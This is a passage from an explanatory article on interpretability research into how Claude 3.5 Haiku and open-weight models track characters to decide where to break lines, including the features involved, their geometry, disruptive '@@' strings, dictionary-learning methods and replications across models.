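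The model combines the two quantities in its late layers. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the feature with the most influence on the output is active when the next word would exceed the line width. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers the probability of "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues report that its two largest inputs are a boundary-detecting feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". The feature that promotes "aluminum" therefore also helps to keep it from being the next token.

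Other models also use a word they haven't written yet to choose the token before it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave open-weight Qwen-3 models incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Features for "accountant" were already active at "is". When the researchers set such features to zero, the models got worse at choosing "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the model chose "an" much more reliably. Most of the effect disappeared when they held all other features fixed, so the noun features work partly through other features that promote the article. In Haiku's graph, the "aluminum" feature likewise acts on the newline through an intermediate feature.

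Hanna and Ameisen studied the features of five Qwen-3 models, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Line-breaking seems to be easier, since even the 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicts some newlines confidently. One likely reason is that "aluminum" would be the next token if the line had room, so the model already predicts it through ordinary next-token prediction, whereas "accountant" always comes after the article. A small model can also get some newlines right without knowing the next word, because almost nothing fits when only one or two characters remain.

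### Features for words that don't fit and words that just do

To see what individual features respond to, Gurnee and colleagues grouped tokens by the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next token, then averaged each feature's activity within each group. Boundary detectors respond to the characters remaining, regardless of the next token. Later features also depend on the next token's length. Break predictors promote the newline and are active only if the next token is longer than the space left. Break suppressors, which make the newline less likely, are active only if the next token just fits.

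With eight characters remaining, one would expect the following pattern.

| Feature | 4-character word | 8-character word | 9-character word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary detector tuned to about 8 | Active | Active | Active |
| Break predictor | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Break suppressor | Weak or inactive | Active | Inactive |

Suppressors respond mainly to close cases, which makes sense. Near the end of a line, a newline is a serious possibility, and the model has to lower its probability if the next word still fits. With forty characters remaining, a newline is already unlikely, so there is little to suppress.

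Both kinds of feature come in families, and some of them affect more than the newline. Gurnee and colleagues show one feature that mainly promotes the newline and another that mainly suppresses it, and both also lower the probability of long tokens. This is sensible because any word that goes on the line has to fit, even if it isn't the word the model predicted.

Break predictors are also sometimes active at tokens that take up no space on the line. Haiku's vocabulary includes a token that marks the next one as starting with a capital letter, so "Aluminum" can take two tokens where "aluminum" takes one. The marker has zero length and would fit on any line, but it has to stay next to its word, so it belongs on the current line only if the word fits there too.

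### Two quantities at right angles

The features show that the model combines the two quantities. To find out how their arrangement in the residual stream makes this possible, Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged these activations for each number of characters remaining and for each next-token length, then applied PCA to the two sets of averages together.

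For values from 1 to 15, each set forms a gently curved path, and the two paths lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. These paths can be much simpler than the counting curve because they cover a much smaller range.

Let a_r be the average for r characters remaining and b_ℓ the average for a next token of length ℓ, both measured from the overall average. One can then represent each combination by the sum

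a_r + b_ℓ

Because the two paths are nearly perpendicular, these sums form a slightly curved grid. The number of characters remaining varies along one direction of the grid, and the length of the next token varies along the other. A flat surface separates the combinations where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

In an idealized grid, both paths are straight and have equal steps, so each combination sits at the point (r, ℓ). The word fits if ℓ − r is zero or less, and the line breaks if it is one or more, so a straight line at ℓ − r = ½ separates the two cases. The table gives ℓ − r for a few combinations.

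| Characters remaining | 4-character word | 8-character word | 9-character word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (break) | 5 (break) | 6 (break) |
| 8 | −4 (fits) | 0 (fits) | 1 (break) |
| 9 | −5 (fits) | −1 (fits) | 0 (fits) |

With eight characters remaining, " tin" is at (8, 4), well inside the region where words fit, and " aluminum" is at (8, 9), just outside it. The two points differ only in the direction for word length, as expected for prompts with identical layouts.

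Gurnee and colleagues give the condition for a line break as i − j ≥ 0, where i is the number of characters remaining on the line and j is the length of the next token. With those definitions, the token fits when i − j ≥ 0, so anyone reproducing this step would need i − j < 0 as the condition for a break.

Because the directions for the next word's length and the characters remaining are at right angles, later layers can read any weighted combination of the two. If both increased along the same direction, later layers could read only their sum. A four-character word with eight characters remaining and a nine-character word with three remaining would both give 12, although only the first fits. If they lay along the same direction with opposite signs, later layers could read the difference, which is enough to decide whether to output a newline. But they couldn't recover the number of characters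 remaining, which the model needs to lower the probability of every token that is too long.

This comparison is simpler than the one in the boundary heads, because both quantities are at the same position in the text. A weighted sum with a threshold is enough. For example, a unit that computes

max(0, ℓ − r − ½)

gives 0 for " tin" and 0.5 for " aluminum", much like a break predictor. On the idealized grid, a break suppressor needs at least two such thresholds, because its activity has to fall both when the word gets too long and when there is plenty of room. Multi-layer perceptrons can compute functions of this kind, but Gurnee and colleagues don't trace the particular ones that do so in Haiku.

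### How well the surface works on real text

The grid consists of sums of averages, so individual tokens follow it only roughly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took the separating surface from the averages and tested it on real data, where it predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC of 0.91.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, according to Google's *Classification*, an online lesson on evaluating classifiers. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Here, each token's score is its position relative to the surface. If we pick at random one place where a newline belongs and one where it doesn't, the first has the higher score 91% of the time.

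An AUC of 0.91 is good for a classifier that uses only three dimensions of the residual stream, but it is less impressive than an accuracy of 91% would be. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many decisions the surface gets right. Google also recommends it for comparing models only when the two classes are roughly balanced, and newlines are rare. A line of 80 characters has about 18 tokens and only one correct place for a newline. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their peaks would catch 83% of the newlines but also flag 17% of the other tokens, or about three false alarms per line.

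The AUC of 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens the test included. Tokens near the start of a line are easy to classify, so including many of them would raise the AUC. If the test covered only the last fifteen characters or so of each line, the classes would be more balanced and 0.91 would be a stronger result.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the classifier, which is limited to three dimensions and a surface derived from averages, and partly to Haiku's prediction of the next word. If Haiku predicts " of" instead of " men" at the end of the fourth Gettysburg line, its activations will be on the side of the surface where words fit, and even a perfect surface will give the wrong answer. One could estimate how much each source contributes by computing the AUC of Haiku's newline probabilities, which are affected by wrong predictions of the next word but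 not by the classifier's limits.

Gurnee and colleagues don't report interventions on these two late subspaces. A direct test would replace the average for a nine-character word with the average for a four-character word at "called". If the model uses this arrangement, the probability of a newline should fall even though the expected word is still "aluminum". T-Tech's replication doesn't cover the decision, so the evidence for the geometry comes from one model. Another model does seem to go wrong at this step. Todd and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's first predicted newline came too early for the next word 33.9% of the time.

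### Wrong guesses, long words and close calls

The average activations for each word length are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't observe the length of the word Haiku was predicting at each token, so they used the length of the true next token, skipping any newline. When Haiku predicts a word of a different length, its activation goes into the wrong average. If these mistakes are fairly random, they pull the averages for different lengths closer together but leave them in the right order, so the real arrangement may be somewhat cleaner than the measured one.

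Words that take several tokens are a more serious problem. Suppose a tokenizer splits " unbreakable" into " un", "break" and "able", with three, five and four characters. If eight characters remain on the line, the first token fits but the whole word does not. A model that compared only the next token with the remaining space would start the word on the current line. After "break" it would have no room for "able" and would put a newline in the middle of the word. A wrapping program never does this, so a model that imitates one has to account for the length of the whole word before it writes the first token. Punctuation that has to stay with its word, such as the full stop after "aluminum", causes the same problem.

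Gurnee and colleagues conclude that linear separation explains part of the behavior, but that Haiku must have a further mechanism, which they couldn't identify, for words of several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest one possibility. In Qwen-3, they found a feature for "accountant" alongside one that promotes its first token, "acc". If Haiku also represents whole words in advance, it could use that representation instead of the next token to determine the word's length, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

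The account also centres on a single expected word, while a language model assigns probabilities to many. Let P₀(w) be the probability that the model would give to word w if there were no limit on the line. With r characters remaining, the ideal probability of a newline would be

P(newline) = Σ P₀(w), summed over all words w with ℓ(w) > r

The model would move the probability of every overlong word to the newline and leave the probabilities of the other words unchanged. Suppose eight characters remain on the line, one four-character word has a probability of 0.4, and three nine-character words have 0.2 each. The chance that the next word is too long is 0.6, so a newline is the better prediction. A model that checked only the most likely word would continue the line, because that word fits.

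Haiku doesn't seem to follow this ideal rule. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. Under the ideal rule, words short enough to fit would have the same probabilities in both versions, but the two distributions were quite different. The comparison is imperfect because removing the newlines also changes what kind of document the text appears to be, which could change the words the model predicts. It's still unclear how Haiku handles several plausible words of different lengths, but the features that lower the probability of all long tokens show that it accounts to some extent for words other than its top prediction.

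### What an early break reveals about the next word

After a newline, the room left on the previous line sets a minimum length for the next word. If c characters remained, the next word has at least c characters, not counting the space that would have come before it, because a shorter word would have fit. Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features that record how many characters remained when the line broke.

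In the Gettysburg example, the first line ends six characters short of the limit, so the next word must have at least six letters. This rules out "the", "of", "and" and most other common short words. The actual next word is "fathers", which has seven letters. The fourth line ends three characters short, and the next word, "men", has exactly three letters. The second line is full, so the next word could be any length, and it is "a".

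In the aluminum prompt, the line breaks with eight characters remaining, and "aluminum" has eight letters. A model that couldn't use the atomic number could still rule out "tin" from the position of the newline if it had a good estimate of the line width, because "tin" would have fit on the line. These features help the model predict the word after a line break but contribute little to placing the break.

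## Inserted characters that disturb the count

The experiments so far changed Haiku's activations directly. Gurnee and colleagues also tried to disrupt its estimate of line length by changing only the text. If their account of the attention heads is right, a symbol that draws the heads away from the newline should make Haiku's estimate of a line's length wrong even when the true length stays the same.

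### Other jobs of the counting heads

To find such a symbol, the team examined what else the heads most important for counting do across a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attended from the newline to the string "@@" instead.

This string is common in the output of Git, a program that keeps track of changes to files. Git lists the differences between two versions of a file in a format called a diff, where each block of changes starts with a header like this one:

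```
@@-14,30 +31,24 @@ export interface ClaudeCodeIAppTheme {
```

The numbers give the block's position in the old and new versions. The code after the second "@@" is a line that Git copies from the file to show where the block belongs. The whole header has 57 characters, but the copied line has only 38. Counting from the "@@" would therefore give a model a better measure of line length in the original file than counting from the newline, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is why the heads attend to the "@@".

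It isn't unusual for an attention head to have several functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of Haiku's line-width heads on a broad sample of text. The head attends from newline to newline, between the pieces of long words, and between the two parts of a year, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". These three uses account for most of the examples they looked at. Attending to the string "@@" is not one of them, so it may be rare in ordinary text, or other heads may do it.

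### Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt

Gurnee and colleagues then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no meaning, without changing the line length. The heads that had attended from newline to newline now also attended to the "@@", and Haiku no longer reliably predicted a newline.

The heads split their attention because a head's attention always adds up to 100%. A head might normally give 90% of its attention to the previous newline. If "@@" gets the same score as that newline, each ends up with about 47%, and the head writes a mixture of its outputs for the two.

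To test whether any unusual pair of characters would have the same effect, the team inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. Most of them moderately changed the newline's probability from its original 0.79, but the newline usually remained the most likely next token. Half of the strings were one character repeated, and their effect did not clearly differ from that of mixed pairs.

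Gurnee and colleagues list seven strings that disrupted the prediction much more: "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", a pair of backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of them look like code or delimiters. Some also mark places where it would make sense to restart a count. For instance, email programs put ">>" in front of lines quoted from an earlier message, and the original line begins after it. It's harder to see why a count would restart at "}}", which usually closes a block of code.

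The moderate effects of the other strings are unsurprising. The word "aluminum" is one character too long to fit on the line, so a small error in the model's estimates can matter. An inserted string also changes the number and lengths of the tokens on a line, and the counting heads rely on both.

### Does the distraction cause the disruption?

The team also measured how much each string changed the heads' attention patterns. This change was correlated with the string's effect on the newline. Many of the strings that strongly affected the newline, especially the code-related ones, also changed the attention patterns substantially.

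This is what the mechanism predicts, but the correlation could have another cause. A few extreme strings can produce much of a correlation, and the extreme strings here have a lot in common. A delimiter may make the prompt look more like code, where lines often end for reasons other than a fixed width. It may also lower the probability Haiku assigns to "aluminum" as the next word. Either change could make a newline less likely without any error in the count, while the delimiter separately drew the heads' attention.

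Delimiters can affect tasks that have nothing to do with line length, so a strong effect from a delimiter isn't specific evidence about counting. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as separators between the worked examples in a prompt. With the questions and examples otherwise unchanged, the gap between the best and worst separator on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 18 to 29 percentage points in three open-weight models. They also found that good separators directed more attention to the relevant tokens in a task where the model looks up entries in a dictionary. This makes it more plausible that one symbol can redirect attention and change the output.

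The best argument for the proposed mechanism is the order of the experiments. The team picked "@@" because of what the heads did in diffs, and only then tried it in the prompt. If the seven listed strings are the only strong ones among the 180, a string picked at random would have about a 4% chance of being one of them. Someone who guessed that code delimiters would be disruptive would have better odds, so the successful prediction is good but not overwhelming evidence.

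A researcher could test this explanation directly by running the prompt with "@@" in it and moving the heads' attention from the "@@" back to the newline. If the probability of a newline recovered to about 0.79, the distraction would explain the disruption. If it stayed low, "@@" would have to be acting mainly in another way. The researcher could also run the reverse experiment by moving the heads' attention away from the newline in the original prompt, which has no inserted characters.

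### Which estimate goes wrong

The attention heads that "@@" disrupts normally attend from one newline to another, like the heads that measure finished lines. The "@@" may therefore affect the model's estimate of the line width more than its character count at "called".

An error in the width could lower the probability of a newline even when it makes the current line seem too long. Suppose the previous line has 47 characters, 27 of them after the "@@". A head that counted only from the "@@" would produce a width of 27. The current line, at 42 characters, would then seem to be 15 characters past its limit, and under the wrapping rule the model should break it immediately.

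But the boundary heads respond when the count is close to the width, not whenever a line is too long. In the earlier example of a curve with three pairs of coordinates, the score is 1 when the width is 47 and the count is 42. With a width of 27, the score falls to about −0.08. The signal that the line is nearly full disappears, and a newline becomes less likely.

The character count could be wrong too. If "@@" were on the current line and a counting head treated it as the start of that line, the count at "called" would be too low and "aluminum" would seem to fit. This error would also lower the probability of a newline, so the drop alone can't show which estimate is wrong. It could help to use the team's logistic probes to read the width at the newlines and the count at "called", with and without the "@@", and see which changes.

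### Asking which text is shorter

In the aluminum prompt, the model is never asked about length. Gurnee and colleagues also asked it directly, in a multiple-choice question, which of two texts was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one of the texts could make Haiku wrongly choose that text as shorter, even when the order of the choices was changed. But if the part after the "@@" was longer than the other text, Haiku chose the other text.

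This is roughly what would happen if the model measured the text from the "@@" onwards. Say one text has 30 characters and the other has 20. If 12 characters follow the "@@" in the longer text, the count is 12 and that text seems shorter. If 25 characters follow it, the 20-character text still seems shorter.

The second case rules out a preference for any answer that contains "@@". It doesn't show that the count restarts exactly at the "@@", because the 20-character text is in fact shorter, and a model that counted correctly would choose it too. Haiku might instead slightly underestimate the length of any text that contains "@@".

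Moving the "@@" through the longer text one character at a time would help distinguish between these explanations. If the count restarts at the "@@", Haiku's answer should change when about 20 characters follow it. If the underestimate is fixed, the answer should be the same wherever the "@@" is. Checking the attention patterns during this task would also help, since the wrong answers alone don't show that the same heads are responsible.

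### Other prompts and other models

The comparison of 180 strings used only the aluminum prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often "@@" would disrupt line-breaking in other documents. Heads can also have odd limits that a few examples don't reveal. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the line-width head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although their earlier examples had suggested that its range extended to 1999.

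A larger study could use the measure that Todd and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B. In 300 documents wrapped at many widths, they recorded the distance in characters between the model's first predicted line break and the correct one, allowing for the length of the next word. One could then insert "@@" at different distances from the newline and test whether the size of the error depends on where the count would restart, which can't be tested with the probability of a newline at only one position.

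No one seems to have published such a test, or a repeat of the original in another model. Todd and colleagues tested line-breaking on ordinary wrapped text, as did T-Tech.

The closest causal evidence from another model concerns delimiters in their normal role. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, followed by a third string. The model tends to end the third string at the same length as the first two. The researchers then replaced the activations at the first two closing backticks with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model now predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length, even though the strings in the prompt hadn't changed.

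Delimiters can therefore carry length information that a model uses, so it is more plausible that a misplaced one could disrupt a length estimate. But the delimiters in this experiment marked the actual ends of strings, and the experiment changed their activations rather than adding misleading characters to the text.

### The comparison with visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues call these disruptive strings "visual illusions" and compare them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with fins that open outwards at its ends looks longer than a line of the same length whose fins fold back over it. They also mention the Ponzo and Sander illusions, in which surrounding shapes change how long a line appears.

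They offer the comparison only as a suggestive parallel. The model and the viewer may both be applying a prior, an expectation learned from experience, in the wrong setting. People learn that objects look smaller when they are further away, so depth cues in a flat drawing can change how large something seems. Haiku may have learned from diffs that "@@" can mark the start of a line's real content, and may apply this in prose, where "@@" has no such meaning.

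The explicit comparison matches the Müller-Lyer illusion better than the aluminum prompt does. In the aluminum prompt, the only measured effect on the output is a less likely newline, which could have causes other than a misjudged length. An experimenter can measure the size of the Müller-Lyer illusion in units of length by adjusting one line until a viewer judges the two equal. Moving the "@@" until Haiku's answer changes would be a similar measurement.

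A simpler explanation than a misapplied prior is that the "@@" might trigger an unrelated function of the same heads, as a split year does in the head that Luger and colleagues studied. The heads would then attend less to the newline, which would weaken the estimate of the width without indicating that the line starts somewhere else.

The heads' output when they attend to "@@" could distinguish the two explanations. If the heads rely on a learned prior, their output should encode a length counted from the "@@". If the "@@" only competes for attention, their output should contain less information about length, not a different length. The prior also has to come from training, so a model that had never seen diffs shouldn't treat "@@" as the start of a line.

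## Choosing tools: probes, dictionary features and geometry

Gurnee and colleagues could run the "@@" experiment because they already knew which attention heads to watch. They had identified those heads only after a false start, and how they did so is useful to anyone planning a similar study.

### The order of discovery

The team began with only probes and patching, partly to test whether dictionary features were worth the trouble, and made little progress. In hindsight, they didn't know what to look for, where to look or how. They trained probes on mixtures of the character count and the line width, didn't expect Haiku to represent the width only at newlines, and used one-dimensional regressions on quantities whose representations lie on curves.

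A researcher can easily choose a mixture of variables by accident. Suppose they probe for the fraction of the line that is full, which is 0.84 both at 42 characters on a 50-character line and at 84 characters on a 100-character line. Haiku represents counts of 42 and 84 at distant points on the counting curve, so the probe must output the same value for very different vectors. It would probably reach moderate accuracy, because fuller lines also tend to have higher counts, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the variable, the layer or the type of probe caused the errors. Patching doesn't help at this stage, because the researcher needs the right variable to compute the averages to swap.

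The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt had separate features for the right variables, which were the character count, the line width and the distance to the limit. But the team still had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, and they couldn't tell them apart by reading passages where each one was active. Those passages don't show how many characters come before a token on its line, and a feature for counts of 35 to 55 can be active on almost any word.

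The team solved this problem with synthetic text. They plotted each feature's average activity against the known count, which clearly showed the range of counts where each feature was active. The overlap between these ranges led them to discover the curve.

Synthetic wrapped prose is good for measuring how a head counts, but it is unlikely to reveal what else the head does. By looking at ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that Haiku's line-width head also has uses in split years and long words. They then applied PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest, and the three uses formed separate clusters. For a head that helps to answer multiple-choice questions, the same method showed one continuous cloud, which didn't settle whether that head has one function or several. They recommend using PCA to generate hypotheses rather than to test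 them.

### Two descriptions of one computation

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curve describe the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the activations of the ten count features specify the character count, just as a position on the curve does. A boundary head's operation can likewise be described in terms of features, as a table of weights for each pair of a count feature and a width feature, or geometrically, as a twist that lines up each count with a slightly larger width.

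The earlier example of a plain circle, with 2.4° per character and queries turned forward by five characters, illustrates the connection. Suppose four count features point to counts of 25, 45, 65 and 85, and four width features point to widths of 30, 50, 70 and 90. The head's weights for the sixteen pairs are then as follows.

| Count feature | Width 30 | Width 50 | Width 70 | Width 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
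| 25 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.10 | −0.81 |
| 45 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| 65 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 85 | −0.81 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 1 |

The twist appears as the diagonal of ones, where the width is five characters more than the count. The table also gives the right score for counts and widths between the features' peaks. At a count of 35, the first two count features each have an activity of about 0.55, as do the first two width features at a width of 40. Summing over the four pairs gives a score of 0.55² × (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1), or about 1, which is what the twist predicts with five characters remaining.

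With ten features on each side, the table would have 100 entries, and Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets. The geometric description replaces each table with a single curve and an offset. The feature description is true but more complicated than it needs to be, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". A single attribution graph can also miss the general rule, because one prompt involves only a few entries of the table. The main pair in the aluminum prompt, for example, doesn't show that the same head also works on lines of 120 characters.

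Geometric analysis also has a serious drawback: to draw the curve, a researcher must already know the variable and be able to measure it at every token. This is easy for a character count, but there is no obvious scale for placing "aluminum" among the words the model might write next. Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone for that part of the task. Dictionary learning finds such features without requiring researchers to specify the variables in advance, so it is the better starting point when the variables are unknown. The team describes its geometric analysis as an existence proof, not a general recipe.

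### Do larger dictionaries cut the curve into more pieces?

The complexity tax would keep growing if each larger dictionary divided the curve more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) warn in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that dictionaries could do this and use up features they need for rarer concepts.

They treat training as a problem of allocation. Suppose concept i occurs with probability p_i, and the dictionary assigns n_i of its N features to it. If L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains when the concept occurs, training should minimize

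Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where Σ n_i = N

An autoencoder needs only one feature for a concept that is either present or absent, so it can use the next feature for a rarer concept. It can use many more features to represent a curve. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of features divided the circle into shorter arcs.

Even a slight improvement can be worthwhile if the curve is used often enough. Suppose a curve is used at one token in ten, while a rare concept occurs at one token in a million and missing it adds one unit of loss each time. Adding another feature to the curve then reduces total loss more than learning the concept does if the feature lowers the loss by more than 0.00001 units per token where the curve is used. The character count is used at every token of wrapped text, so a dictionary could plausibly devote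 extra features to it. In one simulation with a single very common curve, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

If the frequency of the ith most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curve falls as n^−β, the problem arises when β is smaller than α. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured β at about 0.05. Their rough estimates of α, which they call speculative, range from 0.07 to 0.7.

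But these spheres may be unrealistic, because all their points are equally far from the origin. When that distance varied, as it probably does in real activations, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension. Dictionary features can't take negative values, so each dimension needs two, one for each direction. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against their own worry, but they leave the question open. They also don't know how ripples like those in the counting curve would change the result.

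Gurnee and colleagues tested the counting curve directly by comparing three dictionaries of different sizes. The count features had very similar ranges in all three, and those ranges widened along the line in the same way. The researchers call this set of features "canonical" and suggest that the start of the line, where the count is always near zero, anchors it.

Some splitting did occur, though. Three features are all active roughly 20 to 45 characters into the line. One responds at every line width, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly on lines that are nearly full. The extra features therefore represent combinations of count and width rather than shorter stretches of the line. A much larger dictionary might still divide the line more finely, but results from three dictionary sizes are better evidence about this curve than experiments on artificial spheres.

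### What a single feature leaves out

A dictionary can also spread a curve across more features than the curve has dimensions, without dividing it into ever finer pieces. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and examined how they represented known curves, such as those for colours and days of the week. For each curve, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. A compact dictionary would need about as many features as the curve has dimensions, but the explained variance kept rising well beyond that number.

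Calendar years show how this happens. Some features respond to the decade, while others respond to the last digit and so activate once every ten years. Together they preserve the curve, but no small group of them contains it. Bhalla and colleagues call this "dilution" and suggest that it helps explain why dictionaries trained from different random starting points often disagree, since there are many ways to divide the same curve.

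It also makes the labels of individual features misleading. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of a temperature curve in which one feature's label refers to cold weather and another's to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher couldn't tell from either one that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale.

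Automatic labels do worse on character counts. A language model writes each label by describing what the passages where a feature is active have in common. T-Tech found that in open-weight models these labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. This is probably because the passages don't show the count, which is also why people couldn't interpret Haiku's features by reading such passages. Gurnee and colleagues think better labels, combined with AI agents that run their own tests, would have sped up their work.

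T-Tech instead selected count features by how much each feature's average activity varied with the count, much as Gurnee and colleagues had. Ranking features by their correlation with the count would have missed many. A feature that peaks in the middle of the line and falls off equally on both sides has zero correlation with the count, although it carries a lot of information about the count.

### Searching for curves without labels

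Ideally, a method would find the curves without needing a known variable, and several groups proposed candidates in 2026. Bhalla and colleagues group the features of an existing dictionary by when they are active. Let s_i be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't. They then fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. After allowing for all the other features, J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Neighbouring count features are active together, while features for counts of 20 and 100 never should be, so a large positive or negative J_ij would link two features to the same curve.

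In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked poorly. It would be a particularly bad choice for Haiku's count features, because ringing makes some features for distant counts more similar than those for closer counts. When applied to Llama, the new method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, representing measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because the groups can only be as good as the dictionary they come from.

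Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the dictionary itself. Their block-sparse featurizers learn small blocks of directions and approximate each activation as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

where only a few blocks are active at once. D_g contains the directions of block g, and the short vector z_g gives a position within the block. The length of z_g indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction can indicate where on the curve the activation lies. On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder managed about 53%. In the image model InceptionV1, they found that neurons known for detecting curved edges at different angles all read from one continuous curve, much as Haiku's count features do.

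In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran an independent check on 128 artificial shapes. They also tested whether grouping an ordinary dictionary's features after training would work as well. The scores are the average R² for recovering a shape.

| Method | Shapes occur independently | Some shapes tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
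| Ordinary autoencoder, features grouped afterwards | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The right-hand column is more relevant to line-breaking. In a collection of documents wrapped at 80 characters, a count of 75 always comes with 5 characters remaining. A method that groups features by when they are active could easily merge the count with the characters remaining, and a researcher would again be studying a mixture. Using many line widths, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their synthetic text, reduces this risk.

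Block-sparse featurizers still split some shapes between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this problem by making overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. Their blocks had three dimensions, but Haiku's character count occupies six, so fitting it in one block would require a larger block.

Most tests of block-sparse featurizers on real networks, including those in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), a recent refinement, have used vision models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) studies language models using a mixture of factor analyzers, an older statistical method that describes activations as a collection of local regions, each with a few directions of variation. This method may also split a long curve into pieces, and a published version of it failed to recover the shapes intact in the toy test by Fel and colleagues. The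 character count would be a good next test for all these methods because its true value is always known.

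## Repeating the study in open-weight models and other tasks

Nearly all the detailed evidence so far comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not released its weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on it. In 2026, several groups looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models instead. Most of the models they examined have a counting curve, but nobody has yet traced the whole line-breaking computation in a second model.

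### Which open models can break lines

In T-Tech's February 2026 replication, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky tested the widest range of models. They took 1,000 web documents without newlines, each long enough to fill at least ten lines, and wrapped them at 150 characters. Some tokenizers merge a newline with the characters around it, so the researchers counted any token containing a newline as a newline token. They measured a model's accuracy as the share of true line ends where its most likely next token was a newline.

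The GPT-2 models reached 12% to 20%, Pythia-160m 36%, Pythia-410m 64% and Gemma-2-9B 78%. The smallest Qwen3 model reached 39%, and the others reached 61% to 68%. The gap in probabilities was similar. At the true line ends, the total probability of all newline tokens averaged 0.05 to 0.10 for the GPT-2 models, 0.39 for Pythia-410m and 0.58 for Gemma-2-9B.

GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Pythia-410m, yet it predicted less than a third as many of the newlines. Small size therefore can't explain GPT-2's poor results. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text extracted from web pages, where the browser usually wraps the lines. Pythia's training data, a public collection called the Pile, also include source code, emails, chat logs and court opinions, where fixed-width lines are common. The comparison doesn't isolate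 the effect of training data, because the two families also differ in how much text they trained on and how they encode token positions.

Accuracy still depended on size among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data. It jumped between the 160-million and 410-million-parameter versions, then hardly changed, reaching 66% in a model several times larger.

These accuracies cover only the places where a newline belongs. A model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%, so the figures don't measure how often a model breaks a line too early. Even a perfect model would usually miss the end of the first line, because it has no finished line to infer the width from.

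### The curve in seven models

T-Tech then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer of seven models and applied PCA to the average activations at the layer where the probe worked best.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
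| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |

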